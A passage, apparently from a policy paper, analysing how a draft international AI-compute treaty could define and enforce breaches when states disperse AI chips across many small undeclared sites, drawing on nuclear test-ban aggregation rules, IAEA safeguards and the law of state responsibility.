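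The prosecution had some effect. Halkbank accepted restrictions that Turkey had not imposed on it, and its shares rose sharply after the settlement, which suggests that investors thought the case was damaging the bank. But the American government could drop the charges when it wanted something else from Turkey. It would have more reasons to bargain with China, and more to lose from a quarrel. A foreign prosecutor may put pressure on a state-owned company that does business abroad, but is a poor substitute for a domestic one when the evader is a powerful state.

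### Enforcement by exclusion

Hathaway and Shapiro (2011), in *Outcasting*, argue that a community can enforce its law without police, by denying the benefits of membership to people who break the rules. They call this "outcasting", and find it in medieval Iceland, medieval church law and modern international law. Their summary for a legal blog, Opinio Juris' *Outcasting* (2011), uses the World Trade Organization as an example. The organisation has no police or prison, but a member that breaks its rules can lose some of the trade benefits of membership.

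Exclusion avoids most of the difficulty with domestic enforcers, because other states can impose it from their own territory without the evader's consent or the help of its police. The four-premise argument therefore shows only that the criminal offence will fail to constrain a cheating state, not that the treaty as a whole will.

Under the MIRI draft, a state that was excluded could lose access to AI chips. Sales between parties have a presumption of approval, while sales to states outside the agreement have a presumption of denial. A country that imports all its chips would be reluctant to risk that access. The threat of exclusion is weaker against the United States and China, which would be the first members of the draft's Executive Council. The council takes new decisions only by consensus, and each member can veto decisions of the treaty's technical body. Each of the two could therefore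 block its own exclusion, and the other would have to act outside these bodies to exclude it.

A government might accept years of restricted trade if it believed that superintelligence would give it lasting military superiority. Exclusion also depends on detection, as prosecution does, because other states can't withdraw benefits over 600 sites they don't know about.

A reply on the same blog, Opinio Juris' *The Sovereigntist Premise of Hathaway and Shapiro's Outcasting* (2011), asks whether the theory is limited by its assumption that state sovereignty is still the foundation of international law. The assumption matters little for a treaty on computing, since the parties, including the evader, are states. But it does draw attention to a drawback of exclusion. Unlike a prison sentence, which falls on the person who committed the crime, exclusion falls on a whole country, including companies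 and universities that had no part in the decision to cheat.

### How often governments mean to cheat

The argument so far concerns a government that has chosen to evade. If such governments are rare, a treaty might reasonably focus mostly on other problems. Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes took roughly this view in their 1993 article *On Compliance*. They argued that states tend to keep their agreements because governments help write the treaties they join, so the terms usually suit them. Reconsidering every obligation each time it came up would also take a lot of work, and officials feel that promises ought to be kept.

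Chayes and Chayes thought that states seldom fall short of their treaty obligations because they deliberately decided to cheat. The text may be ambiguous, the government may lack the money or skill to do what it promised, or the changes may take longer than the treaty allows. They therefore preferred openness, technical help and discussion to punishment.

George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom replied in 1996 with *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* They accepted that compliance was generally high but thought this might show only that most treaties require little. They called a treaty "deep" if it requires states to act very differently from how they would have acted without it. A deep treaty gives each party more to gain by cheating while the others comply, so it needs a stronger threat of punishment. A compliance record drawn mostly from shallow treaties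 is therefore weak evidence of how states would behave under a deep one.

If a treaty banned training runs above 10^30 FLOP, every state would comply this year, because no one could carry out a run that large. The MIRI draft sets its limit at 10^24 FLOP, and Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models that had already passed it by mid-2025. Governments and companies would therefore have to give up something they now do and value highly. The draft is a very deep treaty by the standard of Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, so the good compliance record of treaties in general is little reason to expect compliance with this one.

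The causes that Chayes and Chayes describe would also be present. Under the draft, states have 120 days to find their clusters above 16 H100-equivalents and consolidate them in declared facilities. If an inspector found 40 undeclared clusters in the fifth month, they might belong to a secret programme, or an overworked ministry might not have finished the work.

Both accounts could be right about different states. Counting known violations can't settle how common cheating is, because successful secret programmes don't appear in the count. A good anti-structuring law will help a great deal if most violations come from companies that a willing government has failed to control, but very little if most come from governments that want what the treaty forbids.

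### Four kinds of evasion

The argument fits best when the central government runs the programme. The leadership orders the 600 sites, a ministry pays for them, and the security services keep people away. Domestic enforcers could act, but nobody will tell them to. The offence may even help the government, which can show foreign inspectors its strict statute and use its secrecy laws against any employee who talks.

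The MIRI draft is vulnerable to this kind of evader because it depends on domestic authorities to find smaller clusters. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments search sales records, interview technicians who know how to build data centres, send in the police if they suspect smuggling, and make owners report their chips. The treaty's inspectors would oversee the process. But they admit that consolidating chips may not give enough assurance if a country could deliberately undermine its own efforts, and they name secret state-backed projects inside member countries as one of the main threats to the agreement. They would seek further assurance from intelligence gathering and challenge inspections, which are short-notice inspections of suspected sites at another party's request.

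*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) rates countermeasures separately against state and non-state evaders. Whistleblower programmes rate high against non-state evaders and low against states. Chip registries that verify each chip's location rate high against non-state evaders and medium against states, and challenge inspections rate medium against both. These ratings are one author's judgements and have not been tested experimentally, but they match what we would expect from the four-premise argument. A whistleblower normally needs a government's protection, and a hostile government can imprison them instead. Challenge inspectors come from abroad and don't report to the government they are inspecting, so they depend less on the local police being on their side, provided that the government lets them in.

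A tolerated national champion is a leading company that splits its own clusters while the government knowingly allows it. Nobody in the government orders the splitting, and prosecutors never open a case. The MIRI draft forbids a party to permit prohibited training by anyone in its jurisdiction, so this tolerance would itself be a breach once the company trained above the limit. The offence could still be used, because a new minister might enforce it or foreign pressure might persuade the government to stop protecting the company. If the company sells services abroad, foreign prosecutors might also reach it, as they reached Halkbank. But the government still decides whether to enforce its own offence, and it will weigh the treaty against the loss of a company it regards as a national asset.

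Some governments want to comply but can't police their firms. For them the third premise is false, and a domestic offence is worth having. Its weak point is detection, which other parties can help with. Something similar happened under the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that phases out chemicals harmful to the ozone layer. In 2018, scientists outside China reported that emissions of one banned gas, CFC-11, had been rising for several years, and later measurements traced much of the increase to eastern China. Chinese authorities, who had the power to enter factories, inspected them and closed illegal producers, and emissions had fallen sharply by 2019. It helped that Beijing had little to gain from the banned gas, and it might have been slower to act over AI chips.

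The last possibility is a faction acting alone, such as a military laboratory or an intelligence service that hides a cluster from the country's leaders. Once the leaders found out, they might want to enforce the law, but they might also fear the faction, want what it had built, or prefer to avoid a public trial. Abdul Qadir Khan, who had led Pakistan's effort to enrich uranium, confessed on television in February 2004 to passing nuclear technology to other countries. President Musharraf pardoned him the next day, and Pakistan refused to let foreign investigators question him. Pakistan had never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, so this was not a violation by a member state, but a member state's leaders would face much the same political difficulty. Khan later took back his confession, and people outside Pakistan still disagree about how much the government and the army knew.

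That uncertainty helps a cheating government. From abroad, its secret programme may look just like the work of a disloyal general or a company that evaded the inspectors. If inspectors find some of the 600 sites, the leadership can express surprise, promise an investigation under its anti-structuring law, and put a few managers on trial while the remaining sites keep running.

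## Defining the violation so that dispersal itself is a breach

An anti-structuring offence requires somebody to find out who split the chips and why. A treaty can avoid much of that inquiry if it limits what may exist on a state's territory and specifies how to add up the pieces. The United States and the Soviet Union wrote such rules for nuclear explosions, and the agreements governing civil nuclear material contain others.

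### When several explosions are one test

The *Treaty on the Limitation of Underground Nuclear Weapon Tests* (1974), usually called the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, bans underground weapon tests with a yield above 150 kilotons, about ten times that of the Hiroshima bomb. Each party must refrain from such tests and prevent them anywhere under its jurisdiction or control, so it can't simply blame a laboratory that acted without permission.

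The 1974 text does not define what counts as one test. Suppose a party sets off four explosions of 100 kilotons each, in neighbouring shafts, at the same moment. It could call them four lawful tests, and the other party could call them one unlawful test of 400 kilotons. Under a protocol that took effect with the treaty in December 1990, explosions at a test site count as one test if they all occur within a circle two kilometres across and within a total of 0.1 second, and the yield of the test is the sum of their yields. The four explosions are therefore a breach, whatever the reason for using four devices. If the party had set them off an hour apart, they would have been four lawful tests.

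This rule probably exists because a distant monitor estimates yield from seismic waves, and explosions this close together can look like a single large one. Without the rule, a party whose test produced a 400-kiloton signal could reply that it had fired four small shots. The rule is too narrow to limit the total energy that a party releases in a year. The protocol also covers tests just outside the 0.1-second window. A party may conduct two tests of more than 35 kilotons within two seconds of each other only if both parties have agreed on how to verify them.

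The 1974 treaty did not cover explosions for peaceful purposes, such as digging a canal, so a party might have relabeled a weapon test as peaceful. The *Treaty on Underground Nuclear Explosions for Peaceful Purposes* (1976) closed that gap. Under the protocols to the two treaties, any underground nuclear explosion at a weapons test site counts as a weapon test, and any elsewhere counts as a peaceful explosion under the 1976 treaty, so a party gains nothing by misdescribing an explosion's purpose.

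Canal builders might have a good reason to fire a long row of explosives almost at once, so the 1976 treaty has a rule for groups of explosions. Explosions belong to the same group if no more than five seconds separates each from the next and if their sites can all be linked by straight lines of up to 40 kilometres each. Ten explosions in a straight row, each 40 kilometres and five seconds from the next, form one group, although the first and last are 360 kilometres and 45 seconds apart. An explosion moved away from the centre of the group still counts towards the sum unless it is more than 40 kilometres from all the others.

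No individual peaceful explosion may exceed 150 kilotons. A group of explosions may exceed 150 kilotons in total only if the other party can identify each explosion and determine its yield, and that party may set up a local network of seismic stations to do so. No group may exceed 1.5 megatons, however well the other party can measure it. A party with an honest reason for splitting a large explosion can therefore do so, but it has to accept closer measurement.

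Weapon designers can't predict yields exactly. The two governments therefore had a separate understanding that one or two slight, unintended breaches of the 150-kiloton limit in a year would not be violations, though either side could ask for consultations about them. This makes intention relevant again, but only for small excesses. A limit on AI chips would need a similar allowance, since a ministry that counts thousands of chips in hundreds of buildings will make mistakes.

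### Iran's unreported uranium

A state can also argue that a threshold exempted it from a duty. Iran did this in 2003 in a dispute with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civil nuclear material under agreements with individual states.

In February of that year, Iran admitted that it had imported natural uranium in 1991 without telling the agency. The supplier had recently confirmed the transfer after repeated enquiries. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT safeguards agreement in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2003) lists 1,000 kilograms of uranium hexafluoride, 400 of uranium tetrafluoride and 400 of uranium dioxide. Iran was storing the material at an undeclared laboratory in Tehran.

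Iran explained that it had understood no report to be necessary, because the total was less than one effective kilogram. This unit gives more weight to material that is closer to being usable in a weapon. Under Iran's 1973 agreement with the IAEA, a kilogram of plutonium is one effective kilogram. For uranium enriched to 1 per cent or more, the weight is multiplied by the square of the enrichment, so 25 kilograms at 20 per cent make one effective kilogram. For natural uranium the multiplier is 0.0001, so it takes ten tonnes. Iran's compounds weighed 1.8 tonnes, but the agreement counts only the uranium in them, which was about 1.33 tonnes:

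1,330 kg × 0.0001 = 0.13 effective kilograms

Iran was therefore far below the threshold, and the agency's own figure was also 0.13. But Iran was wrong to think this excused it from reporting the import. Article 95 of the agreement requires Iran to notify the agency before it imports more than one effective kilogram. Article 34(c) applies the full safeguards procedures to any imported material that is pure enough for making fuel or for enrichment. Those procedures include reporting every change in the inventory, with no minimum amount. The agency replied that Iran should have reported the uranium when it arrived, even though it did not have to give notice in advance.

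Article 95 has its own aggregation rule. Iran must give notice if several shipments from the same state within three months together exceed one effective kilogram, even if each is smaller. An importer could get round this by using suppliers in several states or by waiting longer between shipments. It would still have to report every delivery, so the agency would lose its early warning but should learn about the material.

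The agency found that Iran had failed to meet its obligations, and it did not need to decide whether Iran had honestly misread the agreement. It accepted that the quantities were not large, but it called the number of failures a matter of concern and noted that even 0.13 effective kilograms could be useful for research. Iran had already turned most of the tetrafluoride into uranium metal, which its reactors did not need as fuel. Iran filed the missing import report in April 2003, about 12 years late. The agreement's wording allowed the agency to reject Iran's argument within months, but it had not helped the agency find the uranium.

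The case suggests that a threshold is safer when crossing it adds a duty to one that already applies to everybody. A state that misreads such a threshold, or pretends to, still owes a report. The MIRI draft mostly uses its threshold to decide whether a duty applies at all. Clusters above 16 H100-equivalents go into a register that lists their location, type, quantity and, where possible, serial numbers. Smaller clusters don't have to be registered or kept in declared facilities.

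### What the MIRI draft forbids

The draft's main term is "covered chip cluster", which means any set of AI chips or networked cluster with more than 16 H100-equivalents of computing capacity or memory. Under Article II(16), chips form a networked cluster if they are in the same place, the links between their servers add up to more than 25 gigabits per second, or they are "networked to perform workloads together". The last test matters most for the 600 sites, because once they train a model together they are a single cluster of 9,000, however far apart they are and however slow their connections. The treaty requires a cluster of that size to be in a declared facility. The chips are 600 separate sets of 15 as long as they sit idle or do unrelated jobs.

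Read literally, the definition's phrase "any set of AI chips" could include any 17 chips in a country, wherever they are. That can't be the intended meaning, because Article V lets small stockpiles remain outside declared facilities. The bandwidth test is also unclear. Scher and colleagues chose 25 gigabits because internet connections outside data centres are slower than that, which suggests that they had a single connection in mind. But the definition adds up the bandwidth between separate servers. If every link counts, 600 sites with one-gigabit connections would be far over the limit, and so might 30 university laboratories that never work together. After Iran's reading of Article 95, drafters should expect a government to try whichever interpretation suits it.

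Article V then deals with dispersal in three places. Paragraph 1(c) forbids a party to keep AI chips in so many locations that monitoring them becomes infeasible, but gives no number. Scher and colleagues mention that the IAEA monitors more than 700 nuclear facilities, so a state could argue that 600 sites are manageable. The treaty's technical body can settle this by ordering the party to consolidate its chips into fewer monitored facilities, and refusing would then be a breach. However, it can only do this for sites it knows about, and the United States or China could veto an order addressed to itself. Paragraph 1(c) also mainly covers declared facilities, so it may not apply to small undeclared sites.

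Paragraph 2 lets chips below the threshold stay unmonitored as long as the owner does not combine or network them into a covered cluster, use them for prohibited training, or rotate them among sites "to defeat monitoring". The rotation condition is there because a state could move the same chips out of a building shortly before each inspection, and a simple count would miss them. But chips also move for ordinary reasons, such as a company closing an office, so inspectors would have to show why the chips were moved.

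The closest thing to an anti-structuring rule is in paragraph 3. During and after the 120 days allowed for consolidation, parties may not disaggregate, conceal or reassign chips to evade the requirement, or to make a set of chips stop qualifying as a covered cluster. This clearly applies to a state that takes apart a data centre of 9,000 chips and sends them to 600 warehouses. It applies less clearly if, for example, an intelligence service bought the chips in batches of 15 before the treaty took effect and installed each batch at its own site, because there was never a cluster to break up.

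The paragraph on transfers might catch more of this conduct than the clauses on dispersal. It requires a party to give 14 days' notice of any planned transfer of AI chips, domestic or international, and to wait for approval. Since the text sets no minimum transfer size, a state that secretly moved chips to the 600 sites after the treaty took effect would break it with every delivery. But Scher and colleagues write in their commentary that the draft stops short of formally registering and tracking every loose chip and sale. They may have intended the notice requirement only for chips in declared facilities.

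### The memory limit of April 2026

MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) reconsiders the original definition of a covered cluster, which counted only computing capacity. That definition already forbade dispersed training, but MIRI acknowledged that the ban would be hard to enforce. An evader could collect thousands of chips at sites below the threshold and, if inspectors found one site, deny doing anything prohibited. MIRI's answer was to cover any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of memory, the amount in 16 H100s.

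Memory matters because, in the kind of training that worried MIRI, each site trains the model on a different part of the data. The more memory a site has, the larger the model it can handle without constantly exchanging data with other sites. The A100, NVIDIA's previous generation of AI chip, comes in a version with as much memory as an H100 but about a third of the computing capacity. Under the original definition, an undeclared site could have had about 50 of these chips, with 4,000 gigabytes of memory in total, but it can now have only 16 of them.

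Rahman estimates that the limit cuts the largest model an unregistered site could hold from 240 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up a model, to about 91 billion. An evader would need roughly five times as many sites to train an equally good model. In an April post, MIRI expected the cost of secretly training a leading model nearly to double, but in a paper the following month Rahman put the increase at about 50 per cent for a model of 10^25 FLOP. The work relies on a simulator that extrapolates from smaller published experiments, so the direction of the effect is more certain than the exact figures.

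The memory limit would not affect the 600 sites if each held 15 ordinary H100s, which together have 1,200 gigabytes, just under the limit. If the state had bought H200s, which compute at the same speed but have 141 gigabytes each, a site of 15 would have 2,115 gigabytes and would have to be declared. The state could then move to 1,000 sites of nine. The memory limit therefore makes splitting more expensive for some evaders, but it still applies to each site separately.

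It may also affect people whom MIRI did not mean to cover. The April post describes a limit on high-bandwidth memory, the kind used in AI chips, while the treaty text refers to "accelerator memory". Rahman expects rendering farms, which produce computer graphics for films, to be well below the limit because their cards use another kind of memory. But the treaty's wording could include that memory too. Since 54 graphics cards with 24 gigabytes each have 1,296 gigabytes in total, a small film studio might have to register.

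### Four ways to define the breach

The MIRI draft's clauses mix several approaches, which are easier to judge separately. The table applies each one to the 600 sites of 15 H100-equivalents. The cap of 1,000 H100-equivalents is invented and is stricter than the 2,000 assumed earlier.

| Design | Fact that makes a breach | Result for the 600 sites | Innocent holders it could catch |
|---|---|---|---|
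| Per-site threshold | More than 16 H100-equivalents at one undeclared site | No breach | A university laboratory with 24 chips in one room |
| Connection or common use | Undeclared chips above the threshold share fast links or work on the same job | Breach once the sites are linked or train together | Hospitals that pool small clusters for medical research |
| Purpose | Someone split the chips in order to avoid the threshold | Breach if inspectors can show the reason | A laboratory that sells 8 of its 24 chips to avoid inspections |
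| State-wide cap | More than 1,000 H100-equivalents outside declared sites in the whole state | Breach, with 8,000 too many | Small owners whose chips together exceed the cap |

A per-site threshold is the easiest to apply, since an inspector can count the chips in one building without knowing about the rest of the country. But the evader decides how many buildings there are. A threshold of 8 would force the state to use 1,125 sites, but it would also make many more honest laboratories register. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, suggests that a memory limit might be enough to address dispersed training. If it isn't, the paper presents a lower cluster size as an option, but warns that this would make tracking chips harder and more intrusive.

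The treaty would also have to define a site. Two server rooms in one building are presumably one site, but two warehouses on the same street may not be. The test-ban protocol avoids this argument by using a circle of fixed size. An AI treaty could do the same with a circle of, say, ten kilometres, though a large country has room for 600 such circles.

A test of connection or common use comes closer to the danger of the 600 sites, which is that their chips could be used together to train a large model. It also wouldn't cover most small owners. But there is no breach until the sites are connected or the work begins, and the hypothetical state could then finish a banned run within a month. Inspectors who visited the sites beforehand would find no violation.

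Fast links are also becoming a less reliable sign that chips are being used together. MIRI's *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* examines a training method that threatens the assumption behind bandwidth limits because it needs far less communication than the usual one. If new methods need even less, a test based on fast links will miss more training. A test of common use will still define that training correctly but will be harder to apply. The hospitals in the table show the opposite problem, that a rule can cover too much. They might train a small medical model together over the internet without moving patients' records. If their chips came to more than 16 H100-equivalents, the MIRI draft would treat them as one covered cluster, however small the model was, unless the treaty's technical body granted an exception.

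Under a purpose test, the same 600 sites can be lawful or unlawful depending on why they exist. The state might explain that it had given every district hospital its own computers, or that it had dispersed the chips so that one missile strike could not destroy them all. Either explanation would be hard to believe if all 600 sites had exactly 15 chips, so a more careful government would vary the number between 9 and 16 and put some of the sites in real hospitals. The advantage of the test is that it covers schemes the drafters did not foresee, since any method of staying under a threshold is a breach if that was the aim.

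The purpose test can catch innocent people, much like the shopkeepers who made small deposits to avoid bank reports. A laboratory with 24 chips might sell eight to another university because it can't afford the paperwork of monitoring. Its director would have deliberately turned a covered cluster into an uncovered one, which paragraph 3 of the MIRI draft forbids a party to do. Yet the sale leaves two small clusters that the treaty allows, and treating it as a serious violation would be absurd.

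### A limit on the national total

Nuclear agreements already contain a state-wide cap. The IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), the model for agreements such as Iran's, lets a state ask the agency to exempt some nuclear material from inspections and the other safeguards. Under paragraph 37, the exempted material in the whole state may not at any time exceed ten tonnes of natural uranium, 20 tonnes of the most depleted uranium, 20 tonnes of thorium and one kilogram of "special fissionable material", which covers plutonium and enriched uranium. A state therefore cannot exempt more natural uranium by spreading it across 600 laboratories than by keeping it in one warehouse.

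The one-kilogram limit uses a conversion similar to the one for chips. Plutonium counts at its full weight, while uranium enriched to 20 per cent or more counts at its weight multiplied by its enrichment, so five kilograms at 20 per cent count as one. The model agreement also requires provision for reapplying safeguards to exempted material if the state processes or stores it with safeguarded material, so a state can't use its allowance to hide material in an inspected plant.

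With a cap of 1,000 H100-equivalents on chips outside declared sites, the state in the example is in breach as soon as it has filled 67 of its 600 sites, since 67 × 15 = 1,005. Inspectors who counted the chips at any 67 sites would not need to find the other 533, or to show that the sites were cabled together or created by a state order. If the inspectors already knew that honest small owners in the country had 700 H100-equivalents, counting the chips at 21 of the state's sites would be enough. The state could stay in compliance by declaring its surplus chips and opening those sites to monitoring, which is what the treaty is meant to achieve.

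The nuclear precedent supports the counting rule better than it supports the rule's enforcement. A state has to request an exemption under paragraph 37, so the agency knows what it has exempted, but nobody would request permission for the 600 sites. A treaty could copy the nuclear procedure fully by requiring the state to list every small holding it wants to keep outside monitoring. An unlisted chip would then be a breach even if the state was far below the cap. But that would require a register of small owners, which the MIRI draft avoids.

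Even without a formal list, a government has to know roughly what its citizens own to stay under the cap. A country with 300 research groups that each own four H100s has 1,200 of them and is in breach, although none of the groups has done anything wrong. The remedy is mild, since declaring the chips of 50 groups would bring the country back to 1,000. But somebody has to choose those groups and persuade them to accept inspectors, and new purchases could put the country over the cap again the next month.

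Consumer hardware is a bigger difficulty. If ten million people own gaming computers with graphics cards each equal to a twentieth of an H100, those cards add up to 500,000 H100-equivalents. A workable cap would have to leave out very small holdings or certain types of chip, much as paragraph 36 of the nuclear model exempts gram quantities of material in measuring instruments. Every such exemption gives an evader a new limit to stay under. If holdings below one H100-equivalent did not count, the state would need more than 9,000 hiding places instead of 600, and that many would be much harder to supply and keep secret.

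Negotiators would also argue about whether every state should have the same cap. The limits in paragraph 37 are the same for all states, and the IAEA's board can raise them only if the increase applies to every state. An allowance of 1,000 H100-equivalents might be more than a small country would ever need, while American universities could use many times that amount. A cap that grew with population or research spending would be fairer to honest owners, but it would give the largest states the most room for a secret programme.

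Even a cap of 1,000 H100-equivalents may be too high. Under Scher and colleagues' assumptions, that many chips working together without loss could perform 10^24 operations in about 12 days. If slow connections wasted 95 per cent of their capacity, the run would take about eight months. A state could therefore stay within the cap and still have enough undeclared chips for a banned training run. For the run to take two years without any loss, the cap would have to be 16 H100-equivalents for the whole country, and almost nobody could own AI chips privately. A tolerable cap can limit the size and speed of secret training, but the treaty would still need to ban the training itself.

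The MIRI draft has no such cap, even in the version with the memory limit. Article V sets no total for chips outside declared facilities, and the 2026 conference paper by Scher and colleagues describes the rule as a prohibition on large concentrations of chips there. In their commentary on the treaty, they expect that few loose chips will be unaccounted for once the authorities have catalogued the covered clusters. That may be true in a country that cooperates, but a state with many unaccounted-for loose chips would not break any rule by having them. Article VI allows the Executive Council to limit the number of AI chips that factories make each year. This would slow the growth of a secret stockpile but would not limit how many existing chips a state may keep outside declared facilities.

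The 1976 treaty on peaceful explosions offers a way to combine these designs. It limits each explosion, restricts groups that the other party can't measure properly, and caps every group. An AI treaty could keep the threshold of 16 for a single site, count sites that train together as one cluster, and add a state-wide cap for sites whose connections inspectors can't establish. The clauses about purpose would still be useful against a government that stayed just below every limit. But the hypothetical state would be in breach as soon as its undeclared chips exceeded 1,000 H100-equivalents, even if it hadn't yet connected two sites or trained anything.

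## Deciding whose computers count as the state's

A state-wide cap works only if the treaty settles whose chips count towards the total. On paper, the 600 sites could belong to a defence ministry, a state-owned telephone company, a few dozen universities and a private contractor. If inspectors found them, the government could say that most of the chips were not its own. General international law has rules on when somebody else's conduct counts as a state's, but lawyers developed them to assign blame for particular acts, so they are awkward for counting chips. Many treaties are drafted so that the parties seldom need these rules.

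### The general rules on attribution

In law, attribution means treating the conduct of a person or body as the conduct of a state. The standard rules are in the Articles on State Responsibility, which the International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, completed in 2001. The Articles are not a treaty, but judges rely on them heavily. The United Nations' *Materials on the Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2023) records 453 instances, up to January 2022, in which international courts and other bodies referred to the Articles, their earlier drafts or the official commentaries.

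Article 4 covers the organs of the state, including ministries, armies, courts, provincial governments and officials of any rank. A government can't escape it by giving a ministry's laboratory a separate legal personality, or by pointing to a federal constitution. In 1999 the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's main court, told the United States to do all it could to stop the execution of Walter LaGrand, a German citizen on death row in Arizona. The decision lay with Arizona's governor, and the court held that the governor had to comply with the country's international obligations. Arizona executed LaGrand anyway, and the United States was responsible. In the same way, an undeclared cluster belonging to the state of California would count as the United States' own.

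Under Article 7, the conduct of a state organ still counts as the state's when the organ exceeds its authority or disobeys orders. A French-Mexican claims commission applied this rule to two Mexican officers who tried to extort money from a French citizen named Caire, took him to their barracks and shot him. Mexico was responsible because the officers had used their position and the means that came with it. A government can therefore blame a disloyal general for a secret cluster as a political excuse, but it is still legally responsible. The rule would not cover a colonel who keeps 20 chips in a garage for a private business, because the colonel would not be acting as an officer.

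Article 5 covers bodies outside the state that the law has given some governmental power. If a railway company has its own police, their conduct counts as the state's, but the company's ticket sales don't. Training a model is not normally an exercise of governmental power, so the article would seldom apply to an AI company. It might apply if a firm that the state had authorised to inspect other people's data centres falsified the results.

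Article 8 covers private people who act on a state's instructions or under its direction or control. Article 11 covers conduct that a state later acknowledges and adopts as its own. The ICJ held that the militants' occupation of the American embassy in Tehran in 1979 became an act of Iran when Ayatollah Khomeini decided that it should continue, though the court did not treat the initial seizure as one. Approval alone is usually not enough, so a minister who merely praised a company with a hidden cluster would probably not make the company's conduct the state's. The government would probably adopt that conduct if it discovered the cluster and began training its own models there.

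### How much control is enough

A government that wants to avoid responsibility will work through private firms, so the meaning of "control" in Article 8 matters a great deal. The ICJ set a demanding test in 1986, in a case Nicaragua brought against the United States. The United States had financed, trained and armed the contras, rebels fighting Nicaragua's government. The court held it responsible for its own support, but not for the rebels' abuses in general, because Nicaragua had not proved that the United States had "effective control" of the operations in which the abuses took place.

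The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia used a looser test in *The Prosecutor v. Dusko Tadic*, decided on appeal in 1999. It had to decide whether the war in Bosnia was an international conflict, which depended on Belgrade's relationship with the Bosnian Serb forces. The tribunal held that a state's "overall control" of an armed group was enough. Besides paying for and equipping the group, the state must help plan and supervise its military operations, but it need not direct each one.

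The ICJ considered the overall control test in *Bosnia and Herzegovina v. Serbia and Montenegro* (2007) and declined to use it for state responsibility. The court accepted that the test might be suitable for classifying a war, but thought it stretched the connection between a state's conduct and its responsibility too far. The ICJ still uses the effective control test.

Suppose a ministry hires a company to train a military model, supplies it with 9,000 chips and attends monthly planning meetings. The company then divides the chips among 600 sites. If the test were overall control, and if that test applied to companies as well as armed groups, the splitting would probably count as the state's act. Under effective control, the accusing state would have to show that the ministry directed the company to split up the chips. Any written proof would be in the ministry's own files, and a careful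 official would have avoided creating it. The effective control test therefore has much the same weakness as a rule about purpose.

A state's ownership of a company is also not enough to make the company's computers count as the state's. International law generally treats a company as separate from its shareholders, even when the only shareholder is a state. In one case before the Iran–United States Claims Tribunal, which dealt with disputes arising from the 1979 revolution, a state-owned Iranian oil company had in effect seized an American firm's property. The tribunal did not attribute the seizure to Iran, because nothing proved that Iran had used its ownership to direct it. In other cases, the tribunal did attribute a company's conduct to the state, because the state had used its control to get a particular result. International law also makes an exception for companies that are merely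 a device for fraud or evasion. That exception might cover 600 shell companies with 15 chips each, but it would be much harder to apply to a real telephone company with 3,000 chips and a plausible use for them.

### Answering for everyone in the country

A treaty can avoid most of this by making each party answer for what anyone does in places under its authority. The 1974 test-ban treaty did this by requiring each party to prevent oversized nuclear tests anywhere under its jurisdiction or control. If a private firm had carried out such a test, the government would have breached the treaty by failing to prevent it, whether or not the firm's act could be attributed to the government.

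Article IV of the MIRI draft follows the same pattern. Each party agrees not to conduct training runs above the limits and not to permit "any entity within its jurisdiction" to do so. A party must also report a monitored run in advance, whether the party or somebody else is doing the training, and must report and halt any run it discovers above the thresholds. Under Article VIII, a party may not conduct banned research and must also prohibit and prevent it. The article separately forbids parties to assist such research, including by funding, hosting or supervising it. Scher and colleagues explain that this rule is meant for work split between countries, as when a company in one state employs somebody in a second who operates chips in a third. Each of the three states would have to stop its own part.

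Under Article V, each party "ensures" that every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents in its jurisdiction is in a declared facility, whether its owner is public or private. But the clause against splitting clusters, in the article's third paragraph, applies only to "Parties". Suppose a private company splits an undeclared cluster of 60 H100s into four unconnected groups of 15 in different towns. None of the groups has to be declared any longer, and the company that split the cluster isn't a party. Finding a breach of the third paragraph would require attributing the company's conduct to the state, with all the difficulties of Article 8. The drafters could fix this by adding that parties may not permit any entity in their jurisdiction to split a cluster.

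### Results and reasonable efforts

A state breaks a duty of result whenever the required result is missing, however hard it tried, but it breaks a duty of diligence only if it failed to take reasonable steps. The MIRI draft contains both. Parties must ensure that large clusters are in declared facilities, but need only make "reasonable efforts" to monitor chip sales and detect new clusters. If a hobbyist secretly assembled 20 H100s in a basement, the state might have met its duty of diligence and still broken its duty of result.

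However, the word "ensures" may not be strong enough to create a duty of result. In 2011 a chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea concluded that a state with a duty "to ensure" that the seabed mining companies it sponsors follow the rules had to do its utmost, but did not have to guarantee that every company complied. A government with undeclared clusters on its territory would cite that opinion. Drafters who want a duty of result should write that an undeclared cluster is a breach whether or not the government knew about it.

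The 2007 Bosnia case shows that a state can breach a duty of diligence even when the wrongful acts are not attributed to it. *World Court finds Serbia Responsible for Breaches of Genocide Convention* (Morgan-Foster and Savoie, 2007) describes it as the first case in which one country sued another under the Genocide Convention. The ICJ held that Serbia had broken its duty to prevent the genocide of more than 7,000 Bosnian Muslims at Srebrenica, though it did not find that Serbia had committed the genocide. The duty requires a state to use the means reasonably available to it, whether or not it succeeds, and more is expected of a state with more influence over the people responsible. Serbia had close ties with the Bosnian Serb forces and had not shown that it did anything to stop them.

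By the same reasoning, a ministry that supplied a company's chips would have to do more to prevent splitting than one that had never heard of the company. But a duty of diligence gives a cheating government an easy defence. It can point to a strict statute, a decently funded inspectorate and a few prosecutions of small firms, and argue that it did what it reasonably could. For a count of chips, a duty of result seems better. That duty will put some honest governments in breach because of what their companies have hidden, so a state's efforts should affect how severely the other parties respond.

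### A duty to punish private evasion

A treaty can also require each party to criminalize evasion by private people. The main precedent is Resolution 1540, which the UN Security Council adopted in April 2004, less than three months after Abdul Qadir Khan's televised confession. It requires every UN member to adopt and enforce laws that forbid non-state actors to make, acquire, possess, transfer or use nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. States must also control the related materials and report to a committee on what they have done. The resolution binds even countries that never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, such as Pakistan.

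With a similar duty for AI chips, the other parties could read a country's statutes and object to a missing offence before anybody had split a cluster. A government that had passed the law would also find it harder to claim that it had no power to search a warehouse or prosecute its owner. Article IX of the MIRI draft requires penalties for restricted research, which includes work on training methods designed to evade the thresholds, but Article V has no matching duty to punish an owner who splits a cluster.

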